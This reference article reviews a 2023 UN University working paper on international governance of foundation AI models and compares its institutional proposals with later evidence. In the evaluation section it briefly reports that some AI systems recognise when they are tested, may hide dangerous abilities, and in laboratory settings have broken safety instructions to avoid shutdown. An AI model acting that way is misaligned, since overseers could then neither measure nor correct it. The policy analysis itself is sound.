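# "Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models": the 2023 United Nations University working paper

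## The paper, its origin and its assumptions about AI risk

*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* is a working paper by Jason Hausenloy of the United Nations University and Claire Dennis of Princeton University. The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR) published it in September 2023. Hausenloy and Dennis ask what the UN can usefully do about the most capable AI models. They conclude that the UN should get states and companies to agree on norms and leave technical regulation to others.

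UNU-CPR warns on the cover that its working papers have not gone through peer review or thorough editing. The light editing shows in the contents lists, which give wrong page numbers, and in two conflicting estimates of the number of AI safety researchers. Most of the figures come from other people's testimony, forecasts and blog posts, so the paper is better read as a policy argument than as original research. Part I explains why foundation models are hard to govern. Part II examines four existing organisations that people had proposed as templates for an AI body, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and finds that none would transfer to AI. Part III sets out a role for the UN.

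Hausenloy and Dennis intended their paper for a committee that did not yet exist, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body). The UN opened nominations on 9 August 2023 in an email, which Moreira (2023) forwarded to a mailing list in *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body*. A press release from the United Nations (2023) gave 27 October as the date of the first meeting and summer 2024 as the deadline for final recommendations. Hausenloy and Dennis published between the call for nominations and the first meeting, while the agenda was still open. The UN was also collecting background papers for the new body on models of AI governance, under a call that the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2023) circulated that September. Hausenloy and Dennis do not describe their paper as a submission to that call.

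Much of the paper's urgency comes from events earlier that year. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model far more capable than its predecessors. On 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that the alarm bells over generative AI were "deafening", and loudest from its own developers. Hausenloy and Dennis open with that remark, but their quotation leaves out his later warning, included in the full UN transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing.

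The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that AI systems were unpredictable and open to misuse, and that governments could not leave their development to companies alone. Hausenloy and Dennis cite Clark and include both worries in their list of challenges.

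### What the paper means by foundation models

Hausenloy and Dennis adopt a definition of a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data at scale so that people can use it for many tasks. GPT-4 and the image generator Stable Diffusion are examples. Frontier AI means the most capable systems of a given time, whatever their design. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. The paper also uses a UN threshold for global catastrophic risk: an event that kills more than 10 million people or does more than $10 trillion of damage.

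There is no agreed test for whether a model belongs to the frontier. In 2023 the usual proxy was the amount of compute used to train it, which Hausenloy and Dennis expected to become less reliable as algorithms became more efficient. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts who assess evidence for the UN, has since described a shift towards "reasoning models", which use extra compute while answering. This also weakens the proxy, because training compute doesn't account for the performance these models gain from that extra compute.

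The paper uses its two main terms loosely. Its ten challenges concern foundation models, but most of its recommendations concern frontier AI. A regulator would need to know which category a rule covers, because a small, old model that anyone can download is still a foundation model, yet the case for extreme risk hardly applies to it.

### Ten challenges

The problems start in development, when a model is designed and trained. Training shapes a foundation model's behaviour by adjusting a vast number of internal values, called parameters, rather than developers writing that behaviour by hand. Nobody can tell from the parameters why the model gives a particular answer. To illustrate this opacity, Hausenloy and Dennis cite the researcher Chris Olah, who said in 2021 that the largest model humans had "really carefully understood" had around 50,000 parameters. The newest models, they write, have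 trillions. They call attempts to work out what the parts of a model compute, known as mechanistic interpretability, "theoretical aspirations".

Because developers cannot see inside a model, they also miss some of what it can do. Months after Stable Diffusion was released, outside researchers adapted it to make music by having it generate images of sound, which they converted to audio. Evaluators test a model mostly by prompting it and watching how it responds, which can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that none exists. Many of these tests also take place inside the company that built the model, which has an interest in the result.

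Deployment, when a model reaches consumers or businesses, brings a second group of problems. Hausenloy and Dennis expected future systems to help people design pathogens, mount cyberattacks, spread disinformation and track dissidents. They thought that regulating one sector at a time would become a game of "whack-a-mole". A trained model is also a file, so people can copy it across borders and remove its safeguards. Under the heading of dual use, which normally refers to technology with both civilian and military applications, they argue that companies may drop any safety practice that slows them down because the potential economic gains are so large. They quote a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could automate a quarter of current work in the United States and raise global GDP by almost $7 trillion.

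The last four challenges concern governance and resources, starting with speed. Hausenloy and Dennis write that the capabilities of models grow roughly 6- to 20-fold every year. They took the figure from written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who multiplied three trends:

- the number of chips used to train a model, which was growing 2- to 5-fold a year;
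- the speed of each chip, which was doubling every one to two years, or growing 1.4- to 2-fold a year;
- the efficiency of the algorithms, which was roughly doubling every year.

Multiplying the three factors gives a low end of about 6 (2 × 1.4 × 2) and a high end of 20 (5 × 2 × 2). Amodei treated this product as a rough measure of a system's power or intelligence, but "capabilities" is a misleading label for it because all three factors are inputs and none measures what a model can do. Whatever the exact number, regulators have to write rules for a technology before they know its effects, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma.

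Hausenloy and Dennis also worried about autonomous agents. Programs such as AutoGPT already let a language model make plans and carry them out with other software. Hausenloy and Dennis conceded that these plans were too weak to be dangerous in 2023, but wrote that nobody knew how to control the self-improving systems that leading companies hoped to build. They estimated that only 100 to 500 researchers worked purely on safety. Part III has a different estimate, from a post on the internet forum LessWrong, of about 100 in 2022, compared with more than 100,000 people advancing capabilities. Even 500 would be a tiny share of the field, so the discrepancy does little to weaken the argument.

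The tenth challenge is the dominance of US companies. A few laboratories, using three large American cloud providers, could build the most advanced models. Hausenloy and Dennis doubted that the US government would give an international body authority over these laboratories.

### Why worried companies keep building

Several of the people running these laboratories had said publicly that AI might be catastrophic. Hausenloy and Dennis explain their behaviour as a tragedy of the commons, a situation in which each actor gains by overusing a shared resource, so that all lose it. The standard example is a pasture that herders overgraze. Here the resource is society's capacity to benefit from AI without disaster, and the argument runs as follows:

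1. Societies and their institutions can adapt to new technology only at a limited speed.
2. When technology moves faster than that, people suffer harm, on a scale that runs from individual injury to human extinction.
3. A developer that moves quickly collects the reward at once and for itself, while the harm comes later and falls on everyone.
4. If one developer slows down, its competitors carry on, so its restraint costs it the reward and protects nobody.
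5. Safety teams inside companies have a conflict of interest and cannot correct this.
6. Therefore only binding oversight of all developers can coordinate a slowdown.

Evidence since 2023 supports the paper's opening premise that the capacity to adapt is scarce. The Scientific Panel describes an "evidence dilemma", similar to the Collingridge dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it only when it is too late.

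The fourth step is too strong. By 2026 leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded their own risk thresholds. The Panel's main example is Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to repair their systems. One company's restraint was not futile, because it gave defenders some time. But the company restricted the model's release, not its development, and developers set their own thresholds without outside verification. A defender of the commons argument could fairly reply that it predicts this kind of self-regulation.

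Also, even if voluntary restraint by a single company fails, it does not follow that only binding rules will work. Companies might keep to a joint agreement if each could check on the others, or liability for damage might change what is profitable. Hausenloy and Dennis themselves ask the UN for norms, not binding regulation. They expect binding regulation to come from national governments first and from an international regime only after years of preparation.

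Hausenloy and Dennis consider a rival explanation, that companies talk about extreme risk out of self-interest. Such talk might win them influence over regulation, advertise how powerful their products are, or draw attention away from present harms such as misinformation. Hausenloy and Dennis respond that hundreds of independent academics, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, had signed a statement of concern, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking had given a similar warning in 2014. They add that Sam Altman held no equity in OpenAI, and that several founders had voiced their fears before they started their companies.

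The last point is weaker than it looks because it fits only one of the two founders quoted. Altman gave his warning in 2015, the year OpenAI began, but Shane Legg gave his in 2011, when he had already co-founded DeepMind. The academics are better evidence, as is Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the United Nations account, Yi Zeng told the Security Council that current systems had no real understanding and that AI nonetheless carried a risk of human extinction, which is not how anyone would market a product.

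Independent assessment has grown since. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio (2026) led more than 100 experts who had full discretion over its content. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that participants in a policy dialogue saw that report and the Scientific Panel's converge on many of the same risks. These sources are not entirely independent, since Bengio also co-chairs the Panel, and Hausenloy and Dennis thank Bengio for comments on their paper. Still, it is now hard to hold that concern about extreme risk is mainly a corporate invention. Companies could nonetheless exploit a real concern to shape regulation in their favour, and even a sincere founder can gain from the resulting rules. The working paper's answer does not address this possibility.

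### The technical assumptions in 2026

Measurements published since 2023 provide a check on the growth figure. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the number of chips in the leading machines grew 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, which is below Amodei's range, and that performance per chip also grew 1.6-fold, which is within it. The compute used for the most notable models grew faster, by 4- to 5-fold a year. If algorithms really do double in efficiency each year, total inputs grow 8- to 10-fold, so the 6- to 20-fold range holds up as an estimate of inputs, towards its lower end.

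The best comparison for what models can do is the length of task that an agent can finish alone. The evaluation organisation METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then tests which ones an AI agent can complete. According to the Scientific Panel, that length has been doubling every four to seven months, or growing roughly 3- to 8-fold a year. Agents' progress in software is very fast, though mostly slower than the working paper's headline figure, and it has sped up since late 2024. The measure covers only certain software tasks, so it does not show how capable AI is in general. Later evidence supports the paper's remark that AI was beginning to speed up AI research. Hausenloy and Dennis reported that language models wrote about 3% of the code at Google, while the Panel cites a report that AI developers now use AI for 75% of their new code.

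Hausenloy and Dennis's claim that models advance in sudden leaps remains in dispute. The Panel's trend lines, which average over many tasks, are fairly smooth, and Amodei calls progress "predictable" in the passage of his testimony that they quote. Individual abilities can still jump. The best score on CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Forecasters can apparently predict the average better than the particular skill that will matter next.

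According to the Panel, 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. Pilz and colleagues give the same split for March 2025, so the two figures probably share a source. Their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of world capacity, although they consider the distribution broadly representative. A machine's location also does not show who uses it, because customers can rent it from abroad. With those cautions, the assumption that the United States dominates compute has held.

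It has held less well for models. The Panel counts 59 notable models from US institutions in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else, so the United States has a little over half. The "private" part of the assumption looks stronger than ever, since companies produced 91% of those models. An international body in 2026 would need the cooperation of two governments and their companies, whereas Part I of the working paper mostly dealt with one government and its companies.

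The paper's discussion of interpretability has dated most. Researchers now train classifiers on a model's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether it is being honest. They also read the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Both methods are now usable, but they are still far from explaining how a model works. A written chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and outsiders can use the classifiers on a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access. The Panel lists mature interpretability tools as a medium-term prospect.

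The paper's doubts about evaluation, by contrast, now look understated. The Panel repeats the paper's complaint that companies largely design the tests of their own products, and adds problems that Hausenloy and Dennis did not list. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of public tests, and may have memorised the answers. Some can recognise when they are being tested, and could then hide a dangerous ability. In laboratory settings, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown. This behaviour also bears out the paper's warning about agents, which in 2023 was based on little more than AutoGPT and companies' stated plans. There are still no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In a statement released by the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

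Evidence on misuse is uneven. AI's capability for cyberattacks is well documented. For example, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs to use biological weapons, but the Panel says it cannot yet judge the extent of that risk with confidence. Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth differ by a factor of ten, so the $7 trillion that Hausenloy and Dennis quote is one guess among many. Their point about incentives holds without that figure, because the annualised revenue of leading AI companies rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026.

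Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case to assess. Hausenloy and Dennis were right that release is irreversible. A developer cannot withdraw such a model or monitor its use, and the Panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none". Even for closed models, it calls that ability "maximum but currently insufficient". Part I of the working paper treats copying almost entirely as a danger, but the Panel also identifies benefits. Governments and firms can keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Developers in poorer countries, many of which Hausenloy and Dennis want the UN to represent, have adapted open models for crop forecasts and medical imaging.

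## The case for a new international AI agency, and the paper's objections

By mid-2023 many people wanted a world body for AI, and most of them wanted it modelled on an existing organisation. Altman and Guterres both favoured something like the IAEA. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies. Part II of the working paper examines four of the most popular models.

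Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, made one of the fullest cases for new institutions. Their group included Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They identified the jobs that need doing internationally and grouped them into four possible bodies: a commission to assess the science, an organisation to set and perhaps monitor standards, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint project on safety research. They openly discussed the weaknesses of each, including several that the working paper raised as objections two months later. The main disagreement is that Ho and colleagues treat these weaknesses as unsolved design problems, while Hausenloy and Dennis treat them as reasons to wait.

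Hausenloy and Dennis complain that existing proposals say little about the Global South. That is unfair to Ho and colleagues, whose access partnership would buy or build AI systems for underserved countries, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. The paper is fairer in its other general complaint, that no proposal said what to do before the end of 2024.

### The IAEA: inspecting for compliance

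The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting civilian material to weapons. Hausenloy and Dennis credit it with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 developed nuclear power. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would agree on safety standards and then check that developers met them.

The best argument for such an agency is that it might be able to trace AI chips as the IAEA traces uranium. Training a leading model takes a vast number of these specialised chips, and only a few countries make them. Ho and colleagues add that inspectors could detect large data centres, and that automated monitoring might let them examine a training run without exposing a country's secrets.

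Hausenloy and Dennis object to modelling an AI agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors would have no agreed standards to verify, and testing a finished model comes too late to prevent its development. In 2023 only a few dozen leading experts were running such tests. AI also develops faster than an agency like the IAEA could adapt. The IAEA deals with states, whereas companies build frontier AI, and the United States would probably want its own regulators in place before it accepted international ones.

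The paper's evidence on speed is poorly chosen. The paper cites the one to two years that the IAEA's coordinated research projects take, but those projects are not inspections. The agency's history is better evidence. According to Maas and Villalobos, the IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997.

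Later scholars have taken up these objections, though usually in a sentence or a citation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and cites Hausenloy and Dennis on speed, the role of companies and the difficulty of verification. Hatz contrasts them with a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who argued that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying nuclear ones, provided that the treaty focuses on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Hatz considers the nuclear analogy useful even where it fails, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is informative.

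Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends the idea much more fully. To critics who say that AI is intangible software, Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of the process that makes it. By 2030 a single training run could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield would use this as leverage, letting countries import advanced chips only if they accept the agency's safeguards.

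That answers the problem of companies well, since only a handful could afford such a run and none could hide it. Belfield's answer on standards is weaker because it relies on government testing to supply the missing evidence about risk, and models can now sometimes detect when they are being tested. Belfield hardly answers the problem of speed, since he expects these institutions to take years or decades to build.

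Technical work from 2026 narrows the dispute over verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), current methods can find a large data centre, but it is unclear whether they work on a facility the size of a single rack. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) comes closest to the working paper's first objection: nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and an AI agency without anything equivalent would copy the IAEA's structure without the means of verification it depends on. Inspectors could count the chips in a building today, but they could not determine from that count whether the model trained there was dangerous.

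Creating an international AI agency has not become politically easier. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than a universal one, but it would exclude the world's second-largest AI industry. Others still hope for a universal agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal for the UN to convene an agency by 2028, starting with immediate talks between the United States and China.

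### ICAO: setting common standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that sets standards for aviation under the Chicago Convention, a treaty that almost every country has joined. ICAO cannot enforce these standards directly, but member states write them into their own law and can close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification.

Supporters want to borrow that last mechanism. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a body that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. As Maas and Villalobos describe the plan, certified countries would put up trade barriers against any country that was uncertified or used AI from an uncertified country. Each government would oversee its own developers, so companies would run less risk of exposing trade secrets to foreign inspectors.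 Ho and colleagues add that common standards would save national regulators from working out safety rules alone.

Hausenloy and Dennis accept that this model respects sovereignty and carries legal authority. But they doubt that states could agree on an AI treaty in the current political climate, and they note that ICAO takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard. They also think aviation is the wrong comparison, because ICAO mainly regulates how airlines operate aircraft already built on settled engineering principles, while much of the risk from frontier AI arises during research and development.

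A two-year process for a single standard looks worse now than it did in 2023. At the rates the Scientific Panel gives, the length of software task an AI agent can finish alone would grow roughly 11- to 64-fold in that time.

But a rule that makes developers show they have kept a risk below a set level could last much longer than one that names a particular test, which may be obsolete within months. Hatz finds proposals for such risk limits in work that draws on nuclear safety regulation. Ho and colleagues also suggest that a standards body could work with faster expert groups, and that a few leading states could deal with urgent risks before the rest joined. These measures would shorten the delay for some rules but would leave most countries out at first.

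Hausenloy and Dennis repeat their objection about private companies, but it is weaker against ICAO than against the IAEA, because most airlines and aircraft makers are also companies and ICAO influences them through their governments. The main difficulty is that the governments of the countries with the most important AI companies would have to consent.

### The IPCC: assessing the science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gathers scientists to assess what is known about the climate. Its authority comes from its review process rather than a treaty. Ho and colleagues note that one recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers.

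The argument for an AI version of the IPCC is that experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a panel could give governments a common account of the evidence. Hausenloy and Dennis think it could also keep a registry of existing models and win trust among developing countries and in China. They put the IPCC's proposed 2022 budget at about $6 million and suggest that an AI panel could run on a similar amount.

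They find this the most promising first step of the four, and recommend a scaled-down version, despite a long list of faults:

- It could not enforce anything, and governments could ignore or dilute its advice.
- Climate science took decades to influence policy, and advanced AI may arrive much sooner.
- Companies disclose little about their models, so the panel would lack data.
- The panel would compete with national governments for the few available safety experts.

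The last point makes the $6 million less reassuring, because by the paper's own account the scarce resource is expertise and not money.

Hausenloy and Dennis prefer a panel that cannot enforce, even though they criticise other models for weak enforcement. They do not spell out why, but there is a good reason. An inspectorate or a standards treaty needs states to agree on the danger first, and a scientific panel might help produce that agreement.

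Ho and colleagues call consensus a worthwhile aim in most circumstances, but doubt that a commission with broad political representation could reach it on such an uncertain subject. They think less formal advisory panels may be more nimble. Maas and Villalobos also report Roberts's objection that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, groundwork that AI lacked in 2023.

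Dennis has kept to the working paper's position on this point. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues also draw on climate change to argue that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action.

### CERN: pooling research

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, provides particle accelerators that its founding countries could not have built alone. People use "CERN for AI" to mean two very different plans, which Hausenloy and Dennis usefully distinguish.

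In the first, states pool money and researchers to make other developers' models safer. Ho and colleagues argue for this because safety research benefits everyone, so companies may underfund it. A project with its own compute and engineers and access to leading models could also attract people who would not otherwise work on safety.

Hausenloy and Dennis object that the project might take experts away from companies that need them, that companies might refuse access to their models, and that a single centre would narrow the range of ideas. Ho and colleagues had already raised the first two problems and offered partial remedies. Researchers could hold posts at both a company and the project. They could design many tests without seeing a model's parameters, and much interpretability research does not need the newest models. Hausenloy and Dennis themselves propose a remedy for the third problem,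 a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. With these remedies, little remains of their case against joint safety research except that it would not govern anyone, which was never its purpose.

The second plan is a single laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy and Dennis concede that, if it worked, it would reduce risk more than joint safety research, because every advanced system would come from one shared facility, but they reject it as unrealistic. Belfield also doubts the comparison with CERN. Rival states can cooperate there because particle physics has little military value, whereas frontier AI has a great deal and the risk of espionage is high. Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme.

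### MAGIC: the exclusive laboratory in detail

In October 2023, a month after the working paper appeared, its two authors published a plan for exactly such a laboratory. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, wrote it with Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and would work as follows:

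1. States sign a treaty that bans everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. The suggested limit is 10^24 operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic.
2. Each state orders its cloud companies, which almost all AI developers rely on, to block larger training runs. The states verify one another's enforcement.
3. Members track advanced chips in a directory and stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out or break the rules.
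4. MAGIC starts with models about as capable as GPT-4 and looks for safer designs. It builds more capable systems only after proving the current ones safe.
5. Members share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. Narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans, stays legal everywhere.

The plan answers some of the working paper's objections and concedes or avoids others.

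| Objection in the working paper | Treatment in the MAGIC proposal |
|---|---|
| CERN never banned other accelerators, so it is a poor model for limiting risk | Adds a worldwide ban |
| Frontier AI may soon run on consumer hardware | Would track chips and lower the limit over time, but admits that a compute limit may become unworkable |
| A single centre could slow safety research | Admits this in almost the same words, and adds that a network of laboratories would be harder to secure |
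| Safety experts are scarce, and companies may withhold their models | Expects exclusive resources to attract experts, but does not explain how MAGIC would obtain existing models |
| The United States and leading developers would have to agree | Sets political feasibility aside, but imagines national bans in the United States and a few other countries leading to a treaty |
| Companies that compete for profit have little reason to work together | Ends the race by law and offers states a share of the benefits, but gives companies little reason to accept |

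The compute limit is the most fragile part. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations, so the suggested limit of 10^24 was a twentieth of what OpenAI had already used. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that better algorithms would erode any limit. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, as Amodei estimated, MAGIC would have to halve its limit every year to keep the same capability out of reach, which would bring it to about 1.25 × 10^23 by late 2026.

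Enforcing that would be very hard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later draft treaty, calculates that 16 H100s, the advanced AI chips of 2023, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate they would cross MAGIC's lowered limit in about three months, and nobody knows whether inspectors could find such a small site. The draft treaty keeps the limit of 10^24 for new training, but counts between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025. It concedes that governments could not stop people from using the many models that developers had released openly. Hausenloy and Dennis had predicted something close to this, that AI would spread before anyone could set up a shared laboratory.

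*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that even with limits on compute, progress would continue through better data and algorithms, which is why the same draft treaty also restricts some research. Governments would then have to police ideas, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

Two of MAGIC's precedents are weak. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. But Hatz cites work by Toby Ord on how Soviet spies undermined the project's security. Hausenloy and colleagues also cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries gave up chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry had a safer substitute for those chemicals, but Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge there is little evidence yet for safer kinds of advanced AI.

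The idea has nonetheless gained supporters. Miotti developed it with Akash Wasil in *Taking control* (2023), and they then wrote a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which supplied legal text missing from the MAGIC proposal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists two similar plans for an international laboratory, one of which would take over all development above 10^23 operations. Maas and Villalobos place MAGIC in the tradition of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to give an international authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. According to Hatz, one study concludes that the Soviet Union rejected that plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could see a ban that started with the United States and a few partners in much the same way.

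The dates make it unlikely that MAGIC reflects a change of mind. The MAGIC proposal cites the working paper, and Hausenloy and colleagues consulted many of the proposal's online sources on 21 September 2023, the month the working paper came out. The two papers mostly answer different questions. The working paper is about what a UN committee could usefully recommend by 2024. The MAGIC proposal is about what would reduce extreme risk most if governments were willing to act, and it presents its answer as "one possible scenario". Someone could consistently believe that an exclusive laboratory would be worth having and that there is currently no way to get one. Hausenloy and colleagues also say that a scientific panel or an inspectorate could exist alongside MAGIC.

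The one real conflict is over the future of compute. The working paper predicts that frontier AI will reach consumer hardware before a shared laboratory could open, while the MAGIC proposal predicts that compute will remain a good guide to how powerful a system is. Both predictions have some support. Belfield shows that the largest training runs keep getting more expensive, but Ho and colleagues report that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A ban like MAGIC's therefore gets harder to enforce every year if danger begins at a fixed level of capability. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable systems of the day, an international body could monitor a few very large data centres, which is closer to Belfield's plan.

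Dennis's later work gives some support to the second approach. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) argues that international cooperation is costly and that not every AI issue needs it. One area where it does find strong benefits is the governance of companies that provide compute.

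## The paper's own answer: the UN should build norms

Part III of the working paper turns from other organisations to the UN. Hausenloy and Dennis think the UN's main asset is its 193 member states. Most of these states have no stake in the success of any leading AI company, so together they could put pressure on the few that do. Poorer countries also get a hearing at the UN that they rarely get elsewhere. They face the risks of frontier AI without the direct benefits that the United States enjoys, and their weaker cyber defences may leave them more vulnerable. Hausenloy and Dennis infer that these countries would act cautiously if they were better informed, but this is a guess, since a government that sees AI as a route to development may care more about getting access than about slowing anyone down.

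The UN also has a record of establishing norms. The paper's example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which set limits on weapons in space and has held for decades with little to enforce it except diplomatic and political pressure. But the treaty is binding, so it is a better precedent for a law without inspectors than for non-binding norms.

The list of limits is longer. Between 1980 and 2015, only 2% of UN agendas concerned science and technology. The UN has no direct control over companies, and a small group of governments could cover nearly all frontier development without the other member states. Involving companies is also risky. In the talks that led to the Montreal Protocol, the chemical company DuPont supplied technical expertise but also lobbied for a slower phase-out of its products. The phase-out took more than a decade, whereas a forecast that Hausenloy and Dennis cite put human-level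 AI at around 2030. Member states are also divided, and many now act alone or choose whichever forum suits them.

The paper concludes from this that a UN institution for AI should rely on "moral authority, not technical proficiency". A regulator needs experts, agreed tests and power over companies, and the UN has none of these. A UN regulator could distract from more substantial work by national governments, and the companies and states that matter most might ignore it. Setting norms mainly requires legitimacy and the ability to bring everyone together.

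This is a good case against UN regulation but a weaker case for UN norms. Slow procedure and divided members also make it hard to agree on norms, and setting a sensible norm for testing models requires some technical knowledge.

### The eight steps

Hausenloy and Dennis organise their advice around the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without exhausting them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight principles that long-lasting arrangements had in common. The working paper turns them into eight steps:

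1. Define the commons. As in Part I, the shared resource is society's capacity to benefit from AI safely, and the community that depends on it includes future generations. The Advisory Body should focus on extreme risks and on keeping humans in control of frontier AI, starting at the research stage.
2. Fit the rules to their context. Governments would regulate in their own ways while the Advisory Body encouraged them to converge on best practice. International agreements would follow once a practice had worked in several places.
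3. Involve the people affected. The United States and China come first because they have the most leverage. The Advisory Body should press their developers to work on safety and slow down. It should also call for a halt to open-sourcing frontier models, meaning releasing them for anyone to download, until there is a globally acceptable way to decide which risks to take.
4. Monitor. Regulators would track the hardware used for training, and anyone using a large amount of it would have to prove that their models were safe and secure. Developers would test models for dangerous traits. Others would build this technical capacity, and the UN would help turn methods that work into international standards.
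5. Impose sanctions. The UN would draft model laws for national governments to adopt. Penalties could include fines tied to revenue, the loss of government contracts, legal liability for harm, and export controls on computing hardware for repeat offenders.
6. Resolve conflicts. A mediator could decide whether a model counts as frontier AI or whether a country has broken an agreement. The UN already has widely used arbitration rules for international commercial disputes.
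7. Win legitimacy. Companies would take part because they know the technology best, under guidelines meant to stop them from capturing the process.
8. Work at several levels. Regional and small-group partnerships would try out forms of governance before the UN spread the successful ones. An international training system would teach officials in poorer countries about AI, and the Advisory Body would help those countries take part in negotiations and share the benefits.

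Hausenloy and Dennis set out what they call the most ambitious possible timetable for step three. The General Assembly would endorse a global consultation in September 2023. The Advisory Body would then hold regional meetings in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, combine the findings in a report, and have a draft Universal Declaration on AI ready for the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024.

That left almost no room for delay, since the Advisory Body did not meet until late October. Hausenloy and Dennis also say little about what the declaration should contain. They wanted the consultation to decide how much risk is acceptable and how fast development should go, probably the hardest questions for 193 governments to settle in a year.

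The paper's two summaries of its recommendations are milder than the steps themselves and omit two of the most contentious proposals. Both leave out the halt to open-sourcing, although the executive summary does call for a halt to "dangerous research", and both replace sanctions with support for regulation or national legislation.

### How closely the steps follow Ostrom

Later research has tested Ostrom's principles extensively. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and coded 77 cases of communities managing natural resources. A case supported a principle if the principle was present and management succeeded, or if the principle was absent and management failed. The middle column of the table gives the number of supportive cases for each unsupportive one, with a separate figure for each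 part of a two-part principle.

| Ostrom's principle | Supportive cases per unsupportive case | The working paper's version |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and around the resource | 5.3 and 2.2 | The users are everyone, now and in future, and the resource is a capacity |
| Rules that suit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions | 5.0 and 10.0 | First part only |
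| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 2.8 | The United States and China first, with consultations for the rest |
| Monitors are present, and they are users or answer to users | 3.8 and 11.7 | First part only |
| Penalties that increase with the offence | 2.3 | Fines that rise until a company complies |
| Quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes | 3.2 | Mediation with UN help |
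| Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to create their own institutions | 2.2 | Key actors accept the governing body as legitimate |
| Several layers of organisation, one within another | 2.0 | National, regional, small-group and global governance |

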